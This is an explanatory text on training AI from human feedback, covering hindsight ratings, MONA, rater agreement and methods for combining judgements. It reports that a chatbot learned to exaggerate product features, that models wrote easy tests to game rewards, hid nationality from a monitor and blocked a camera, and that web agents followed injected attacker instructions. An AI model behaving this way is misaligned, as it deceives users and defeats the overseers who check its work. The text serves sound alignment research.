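1. The chatbot answers the shopper's questions about three products.
2. A simulated shopper buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model simulates the result, such as whether the product has the feature the shopper wanted.
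4. The rater judges the chatbot's advice in light of that result.

The researchers scored the shopper's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid 500 when the cheapest suitable option was 400 got 0.8.

Training a chatbot on immediate ratings raised users' satisfaction but pushed the true benefit to them below zero. The chatbot had learned to exaggerate, for instance by claiming that a television had a feature it lacked. With hindsight judgements, satisfaction and benefit rose together. A language model supplied the training judgements, but the chatbot trained with hindsight also did better in a study with human participants.

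An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by describing a product more favourably. This can't change the simulated result, even if the simulation is inaccurate, but the chatbot might still learn to steer people towards products that the simulator overrates.

Real outcomes avoid that problem but take longer to arrive and depend on many things besides the learner's behaviour. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from its replies.

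### Separate checks

Another remedy is to combine approval with a separate measure, such as correctness or safety, though the effect depends on how developers combine them. Suppose a cheerful goodbye lowers a reply's helpfulness score by 0.1 and raises its predicted chance of a heart by 0.3. Adding the scores with Meta's weights, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, changes the total by 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.02, so training makes the goodbye more likely. If developers lower the weight on hearts to 0.1 and leave the other unchanged, the total changes by −0.04 and training makes the goodbye less likely.

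In a weighted sum, enough approval can always make up for a loss elsewhere. Han and colleagues therefore suggest counting hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough, though they did not test this. Such a minimum limits how much helpfulness the learner can give up, but it protects only against faults that the check can detect, and it rules out some replies that users would have liked.

### MONA: rewarding foresight instead of results

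A learner can also exploit its raters through a series of steps that each look harmless, for instance by first weakening a test and then passing it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to remove the incentive for such plans.

An ordinary learner chooses actions for their immediate reward plus the expected future rewards. A MONA learner replaces the future rewards with a forecast, and chooses the action with the highest value of

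reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

Like TAMER, the method gives an action no credit for rewards that arrive later. The overseer may be a person or a model and must make the forecast without seeing what the action led to.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Valid tests earn 1 point, whether they are easy or thorough. The program then earns 1 point if the tests are easy, but only 0.6 on average if they are thorough.

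| Tests | Reward now | Later reward | Ordinary total | Overseer's forecast | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The ordinary learner writes easy tests to earn more reward later, while the MONA learner writes thorough ones because the overseer expects them to be more useful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA learner has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. They tested the method in three settings designed to provoke exploitation:

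- In a programming task like the one above, ordinary training produced trivially easy tests and programs that failed on better, hidden tests. MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.
- A model assessing loan applications was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in its notes, where a monitor missed it. MONA did not.
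- In a simple grid world, an ordinary learner blocked a camera so that it could collect the same reward twice. A MONA learner completed the task as intended.

MONA worked even when the forecasts contained some errors, but the exploitation could return when approval depended on actual outcomes. Crediting a judgement to earlier actions, as COACH does, would also restore the learner's incentive to plan for later approval.

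MONA's main drawback is that the learner can't discover good plans that the overseer doesn't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer's forecast would have discouraged that move. Someone also has to provide a forecast for every step. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits they considered limited, but suggest it as an option for far more capable systems.

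MONA also doesn't address single actions that wrongly get a yes, such as a flattering reply, and the learner can still gain by making an action sound more useful than it is. Hindsight judgements address that problem, but they rely on the outcomes that MONA excludes. Hindsight judgements therefore suit a chatbot that gives one piece of advice better than an agent that can spend many steps influencing the result people will judge it by.

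## Keeping raters consistent and combining their judgements

Raters who judge at the right moment may still apply different standards. For example, two people who watch a robot finish its task can disagree about whether its detour was progress. Designers can reduce such disagreements by preparing raters, and they can combine several people's judgements of the same behaviour. Both approaches work less well when raters share a mistake or disagree for good reasons.

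### Deciding the borderline cases in advance

"Did that advance the goal?" leaves each rater to decide whether a sensible but failed search counts. For agents that operate a computer, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, settled this with a written definition. An action counts as *aligned* if it meets three conditions:

- It serves the user's instruction, not one that an attacker has planted on a web page.
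- It has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences.
- It can reasonably be seen as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the user's task.

An aligned action may be inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful. Under this rule, raters answer yes to the grid robot's step left because it starts a genuine detour, but they would answer no if the rule required the shortest route. Either rule can work, provided all the raters use the same one.

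One experienced person first removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen. Three people then labelled each of the remaining 2,264 steps independently, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.84. The kinds of misaligned step in the data probably made agreement easier. More than half followed an attacker's instructions, and the researchers created others by inserting unwanted subgoals, such as deleting a file. Such steps are easier to recognise than an honest mistake.

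Instructions can also rank the evidence that raters use. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed attempts that an automatic evaluator had marked as failures. They relied first on the state of the website, then on screenshots, the record of which actions had worked, and the agent's final answer. The agent's notes came last and could not override the other evidence. An incomplete answer, or an intention that the agent never carried out, still counted as a failure.

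Across four versions of the agent, each tested on 165 tasks, the reviewers found 47 successes that the evaluator had missed, often because a correct answer was in the wrong format. Counting these raised the success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The reviewers looked only at rejected attempts, so they could not correct false yeses.

### Pilot rounds

Designers rarely foresee every borderline case, but a pilot round can reveal many of them. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, used this protocol for seven labelling tasks:

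1. All ten raters label the same 50 or so items, using draft instructions.
2. The raters send in questions. The researchers give everyone the same answers and revise the instructions.
3. Five of the ten raters label each of 1,500 items, without seeing one another's answers.

The work cost $4,078, or about 8 cents per label. Kappa was lowest, at 0.39, for the only task with two options, a judgement about the privacy of medical information. It was highest, at 0.84, for sorting bills into 31 categories. So having only two possible answers does not necessarily make a question easy to answer consistently. Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of the tasks, which assumes that the clarifications removed all the misunderstandings.

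In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical evidence. They agreed poorly on the first 30 documents judged by two people. Clearer instructions helped, but the evaluators still disagreed about the patients and outcomes that the summaries described. The researchers then asked them to discuss their largest disagreements and reach a consensus. Afterwards, agreement on 15 new documents was significantly higher than on all 75 double-labelled documents together. New documents are the fairest test because people tend to agree about cases they have just discussed.

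#### What instructions leave unsolved

Even experts with written criteria often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 doctors of whether chatbot replies to health questions met particular criteria. Usually two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. The doctors said yes 77 per cent of the time, and if they had answered at random at that rate, they would have disagreed in about 35 per cent of cases. That implies a kappa of a little under 0.4.

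| Work | What raters judged | Raters per item | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Whether a computer action was aligned | 3 | 0.84 |
| AgentProcessBench | Whether an agent's step was good, neutral or bad | 2 | 0.77 |
| Ke and colleagues, two-option task | Privacy of medical information | 5 | 0.39 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a reply met a criterion | Usually 2 | Just under 0.4 |

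Differences in strictness explained little of the doctors' disagreement. The identity of the doctor accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in answers, and the criterion accounted for 15.8 per cent. The remaining 82 per cent depended on the particular case or on chance. Removing the votes of the seven doctors with the most unusual approval rates lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Training these doctors to be equally strict would therefore achieve little, although it might help crowdworkers like those who watched a robot press a button, whose strictness varied much more.

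Missing information or ambiguous wording in the health question multiplied the odds of disagreement between raters by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving raters more context may therefore reduce disagreement more than giving them longer instructions. The gain is likely to be modest, since these problems explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

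### Test items and second opinions

Designers can check raters with *test items*, whose correct answers they already know. A short test often gives the wrong result. PRM800K's test had 30 questions and a pass mark of 75 per cent, so a rater who judges 80 per cent of items correctly would fail it about 24 per cent of the time, and one who judges 70 per cent correctly would pass it about 28 per cent of the time.

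Mixing further test items into the work gives a better estimate of a rater's accuracy and can show whether their standard is drifting. The test also needs enough items whose correct answer is "yes" and enough whose correct answer is "no", or a rater who always gives the same answer could pass.

In *double labelling*, two people judge the same item independently, and a third person or a discussion settles any disagreement, which is called *adjudication*. Double labelling every item takes at least twice as much work, so Gan and colleagues sent only ambiguous cases for a second review. This misses cases in which the first reviewer is confident but wrong.

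### Splitting progress into subgoals

A rater can also answer several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Gan and colleagues divided each web task into subgoals that someone could verify, and defined progress as the share completed so far:

progress = subgoals completed / all subgoals

Suppose an agent has to find a product, put it in the basket, enter an address and submit the order. After the first three steps, its progress is 0.75. If it then empties the basket, its progress falls to 0.5. As with potential-based shaping, a learner rewarded for changes in progress can't accumulate reward by repeatedly filling and emptying the basket.

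Raters often agree more when the questions are narrower. In *Consultation Checklists* (2022), people evaluated computer-generated medical notes by marking items as present or absent and correct or incorrect. They agreed with each other much more than people in an earlier study who counted errors, although the two studies also used different notes and raters.

The wording of each question matters too. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), pairs of experts judged clarifying questions about technical posts. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.15 on which question was best but 0.58 on whether a question was valid. Each expert usually found the other's favourite acceptable. "Was that the best move?" may therefore be a poor question for raters when several moves are good, even though it is more precise than "Was that progress?"

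High agreement on each subgoal doesn't guarantee agreement on the whole task. If two raters agree on each of five subgoals 95 per cent of the time, and agreement on one subgoal is independent of agreement on the others, they agree on all five only 77 per cent of the time.

#### What a checklist misses

Weighting subgoals equally can misrepresent how useful an agent's work is. An agent that does everything except submit the order scores 0.75 for progress, but the user gets nothing. A useful search that rules out a wrong page may complete no subgoal.

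A list of results also reveals little about how the learner achieved them. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that correctly answered a question about an actor but wasted eight rounds of searching along the way. One agent also confirmed the answer even though its own reasoning contradicted it. Five of the nine labelled steps got a no, but the attempt would have received full marks on a checklist that covered only the answer.

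Checklist items that look sensible can make the total less accurate. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) examined 102 automatically generated items that reduced agreement with people's overall evaluations. On manual review, more than 85 per cent of them looked consistent and usable. If raters give an overall verdict as well as completing the checklist, designers can see when the items leave out something that raters care about.

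### Raters who use AI

Instructions and test items rely on raters doing the judging themselves. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) described how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies.

On 22 September, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The article draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors. One said that people were caught "all the time", and another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete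 a task. Cox doesn't report how many people were caught, so the article shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

OpenAI's projects also use contractors to check other contractors' work. These checkers are told not to use AI-detection tools because they are unreliable. They look for signs of AI use such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and they must not tell raters what made them suspicious. A yes-or-no answer contains no prose, so a checker would have only the rater's speed and pattern of answers to examine.

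Raters who secretly use chatbots can raise agreement statistics without making their judgements more accurate. Two raters who paste the same reply into the same chatbot will usually agree, even when the chatbot is wrong. If they use different chatbots or instructions, they may apply very different standards. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes in wording or the choice of model shifted AI-generated labels by 12 to 85 percentage points in tests on business texts. Designers can't measure the errors of a chatbot that a rater uses secretly, as they could with an AI judge they chose themselves.

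A fourth contractor, who had rated for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, but doubted this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too. Whether that is true depends on how the company combines the raters' judgements.

### Majority votes

The simplest method is to use the answer that most raters give. Suppose three raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

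0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Voting improves accuracy more for accurate raters than for mediocre ones, and it reduces accuracy when raters are usually wrong. The third vote is often unnecessary. Two raters who are each 80 per cent accurate agree on 68 per cent of items, and a third cannot change those results. Asking the third rater only about the other 32 per cent gives the same 89.6 per cent accuracy as asking all three about every item, with an average of 2.32 judgements per item instead of 3.

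Giving raters equal votes can also make the combined judgement less accurate than the best rater's alone. If one rater is 90 per cent accurate and two are 60 per cent accurate, the majority is right 79.2 per cent of the time.

### Dawid–Skene: estimating each rater's errors

In 1979, Dawid and Skene introduced a method that estimates raters' error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. For yes-or-no judgements, it works as follows:

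1. Take the majority answer to each item as provisionally correct.
2. For each rater, calculate how often they say yes to items that are provisionally right, and how often they say yes to items that are provisionally wrong.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each item is right.
4. Return to step 2, counting an item with a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 of a right item and 0.3 of a wrong one. Stop when the probabilities barely change.

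Suppose a generous rater approves 95 of 100 right moves and 50 of 100 wrong ones. A yes is then 1.9 times as likely after a right move as after a wrong one, and a no is a tenth as likely. For a move equally likely to be right or wrong, this rater's yes raises the probability that it was right to 66 per cent, and their no lowers it to 9 per cent. Using a single accuracy figure, in this case 72.5 per cent, would give both answers equal weight.

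The method can even use ratings from someone who is reliably wrong, by treating their yes as evidence for a no. But the majority must be right more often than not at the start, or the method may end up with the opposite of the correct answers.

#### How much it improves on voting

In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested these methods on simulated votes about whether an item belonged in a category. The 12 raters were five experts (85 to 97 per cent accurate), five mediocre raters (58 to 72 per cent) and two bad ones (35 to 50 per cent). With three, five or seven votes per item, Dawid–Skene was 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The lead fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without the two bad raters. It grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters gave more false noes than false yeses, which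 a method with separate error rates can take into account.

A simpler weighting scheme, taken from a commercial system, barely improved on majority voting. Each rater started with a weight of 1, gained 0.1 for agreeing with the result and lost 0.1 for disagreeing, within limits of 0 and 2. Anyone who agreed more than half the time eventually reached the upper limit, so experts and mediocre raters typically ended with the same weight.

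If a rater is equally accurate on right and wrong items, the rater's weight should be ln(C/(1 − C)), as in Advise, where C is that accuracy. A rater who is 90 per cent accurate should have a weight of 2.20 and one who is 60 per cent accurate a weight of 0.41, so the first counts more than five times as much.

Better labels also improved the models Beskorovainyi trained on them, but by less. The more accurate of two text classifiers scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher on a 100-point accuracy measure when trained on Dawid–Skene labels than when trained on majority labels. The other gained less than one point.

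#### An advantage of yes and no

Dawid–Skene needs enough judgements from each rater to estimate their error rates. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), which combines scores from AI judges, points out that the method learns a separate table for each judge, showing how often they give each score to items of each true level. This requires estimating 110 independent numbers per rater for scores from 0 to 10, but only two for yes-or-no judgements.

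Ahn proves that a method treating scores as ordered needs several times fewer items than Dawid–Skene to reach the same accuracy. When judges can only answer yes or no, both methods estimate two numbers per judge, so much of that advantage should disappear.

### GLAD: allowing for hard items

Dawid–Skene assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every item, so someone who happens to judge mostly hard items may look careless. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, estimates the difficulty of each item as well as the ability of each rater. It sets the probability of a correct judgement at

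P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the rater's ability, and β is always positive and larger for easier items. The table shows the results for two raters.

| Item | Able rater (α = 2) | Weak rater (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (β = 2) | 98% | 73% |
| Medium (β = 1) | 88% | 62% |
| Hard (β = 0.2) | 60% | 52% |

Like Dawid–Skene, GLAD alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating its other parameters. If normally reliable raters disagree about an item, it can raise its estimate of the item's difficulty instead of lowering its estimates of their ability.

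GLAD uses a single ability parameter for each rater, so it cannot represent a generous rater whose noes are more informative than their yeses. It also needs several judgements per item. With two, as in most of the doctors' cases, the only evidence of an item's difficulty is whether the raters agreed, and that evidence is weak.

### MTIRL: learning whom to trust during training

Researchers usually apply Dawid–Skene and GLAD to a finished collection of judgements, but a learner in training may need an answer after every action. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, designed a system that updates its trust in each rater as it goes. The name stands for Multi-Trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning. Each rater's trust is an estimate of the probability that their judgement is correct:

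trust = (evidence for + 1) / (evidence for + evidence against + 2)

A new rater has a trust of 0.5. A rater with 8 units of evidence in their favour and none against has a trust of 0.9, and one with 5 for and 3 against has 0.6.

Suppose two raters with a trust of 0.6 say yes to an action, and one with a trust of 0.9 says no. The system compares two explanations:

- If yes is correct, the first two raters were right and the third was wrong: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036.
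- If no is correct, the first two were wrong and the third was right: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144.

If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability that yes is correct is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144), or 20 per cent. The combined judgement is therefore no, even though only one rater said no and a majority vote would have approved the action.

#### Starting out, and asking again

Early trust values depend on little evidence, so a lucky rater could dominate the result. MTIRL therefore mixes in a simpler vote that adds up each side's trust. In the example, yes would get 1.2 out of 2.1, or 57 per cent. The simpler vote's weight falls as evidence accumulates. With 8 units of evidence about each rater, the weight is 0.2, so the final probability of yes is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.57, or about 27 per cent.

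The gap between the probabilities of no and yes, about 0.45, measures the system's confidence. The rater who said no gains 0.45 units of evidence in their favour, and each of the others gets 0.45 units against them. If the learner later repeats the action in the same state, the system asks the raters again with probability 0.55 and otherwise reuses the stored judgements.

In a test with 50 simulated raters and 1,000 questions, each answered by about five raters, this method was the most accurate in almost every setting. Majority voting did slightly better only when all raters were equally reliable and less than 75 per cent accurate. Equal reliability left the method no differences between raters to learn. Guo and colleagues did not compare their method with Dawid–Skene.

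They also trained a learner with five simulated raters on a ten-by-ten grid with cliffs. When the raters' accuracy averaged 70 per cent, the learner came about 90 per cent of the way to the best solution, compared with 70 per cent when it had a single rater. Asking after every action took about ten times as many questions and usually worked less well, because new mistakes could replace correct answers. If the learner never asked again, one wrong judgement could trap it in a loop.

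Like Advise, the system assumes that the correct judgement of an action never changes, so it might treat raters as less reliable if they raise their standard as the learner improves.

### Mistakes that raters share

All these methods assume that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in 10 per cent of attempts, the camera angle makes a failed grasp look successful and every rater judges it wrongly. If each rater is independently right in 88.9 per cent of the other attempts, each is still right 80 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of three is then right 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 89.6 per cent if all mistakes were independent. It takes a majority of seven to reach 89.6 per cent, and no number of raters can exceed 90 per cent.

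Estimating raters' reliability doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Dawid–Skene would treat the unanimous yeses as strong evidence that the grasps succeeded. If one rater noticed the failures, that rater's correct noes would count as errors. Three raters who secretly use the same chatbot will agree so often that the method may wrongly rate them as experts.

Careful instructions can also lead every rater to make the same mistake, for example judging the grid robot by its straight-line distance from the charger. Designers therefore need evidence beyond the raters' judgements, such as footage from a second camera, the recorded state of a website or a check on what happened later.

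### Disagreement that is not error

Methods that estimate reliability also assume that each question has one correct answer. If 70 per cent of people want a delivery robot to hurry and 30 per cent want it to keep its distance, Dawid–Skene and MTIRL may come to treat the minority as bad raters. Whether that is a fault depends on why the designers asked for judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters.

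Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' standard to cases the designers have no time to judge. Test items and majority votes suit this role, and designers can overrule any rater who gets the standard wrong.

When judgements are treated as *evidence*, raters provide information that the designers lack. If the question is factual, designers should choose people with relevant knowledge, and agreement among them is a good sign. If the question is what a community finds acceptable, designers need a representative sample and should usually keep the percentage of yes answers instead of reducing the answers to a single yes or no.

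When raters serve as an *authority*, they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects. Coyne argues that the group must therefore be random or representative, and that the designers must probably also agree to be bound by its decisions. Low agreement among raters is then no reason to discard anyone's judgement. Majority rule may still be fair, but it needs a moral justification as well as a statistical one.

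#### One reward model or several

The case for a single standard is strongest when the question is factual, such as whether a parcel has arrived, because the answer does not depend on who ordered it. A single standard also lets developers use every judgement to train the same reward model, and gives them only one policy to test.

Averaging works badly when people want different things. If half the users approve only of a fast robot and the other half only of a slow one, a pooled reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance of a yes at either speed. A robot that moves at medium speed might please nobody. Training a separate reward model for each user would avoid this, but few people give enough judgements to train one.

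Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise called PREC (Preference-based REward Clustering), which sorts users into a few groups based on their good-or-bad judgements:

1. A neural network learns to represent the robot's movements from unlabelled recordings, by predicting what happens next.
2. The designers choose the number of groups, and each group gets its own reward model.
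3. The program assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their judgements.
4. Each reward model trains mainly on its own group's judgements. Other users' judgements get a small weight, so that a group with few members does not learn from too little data.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4, then trains one policy for each group.

Suppose a user judges three movements good, good and bad. The first group's reward model gave them chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 of being judged good, so the probability of these answers under that model is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.39. The second group's model gave chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the probability is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.08. If the user was equally likely beforehand to belong to either group, the probability that they belong to the first is now about 83 per cent. The alternation resembles Dawid–Skene, except that it estimates what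 each group likes instead of how often each rater is wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 simulated users, who each judged 50 or 100 short clips of simulated walking robots. The users gave different weights to qualities such as stability and energy use. With three or five groups, PREC produced higher satisfaction than either a pooled reward model or separate ones, both on average and among the least satisfied 30 per cent of users. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers changed 16 or 28 per cent of the judgements to imitate human mistakes.

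The researchers programmed these users to differ only in taste. A group of real raters might instead share a misunderstanding, which the clustering cannot distinguish from a shared preference.

Asking raters the same question twice can help separate chance errors from stable differences between them. If raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, much of the disagreement is probably chance. If each rater is consistent but the group is split, the raters are applying different standards, and designers still have to find out whether those standards reflect facts or preferences.

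Coyne recommends dividing judgements into separate questions and choosing the raters' role for each. For a delivery robot, designers could use one standard for whether the parcel arrived undamaged but let groups of users differ on how closely the robot may pass them.
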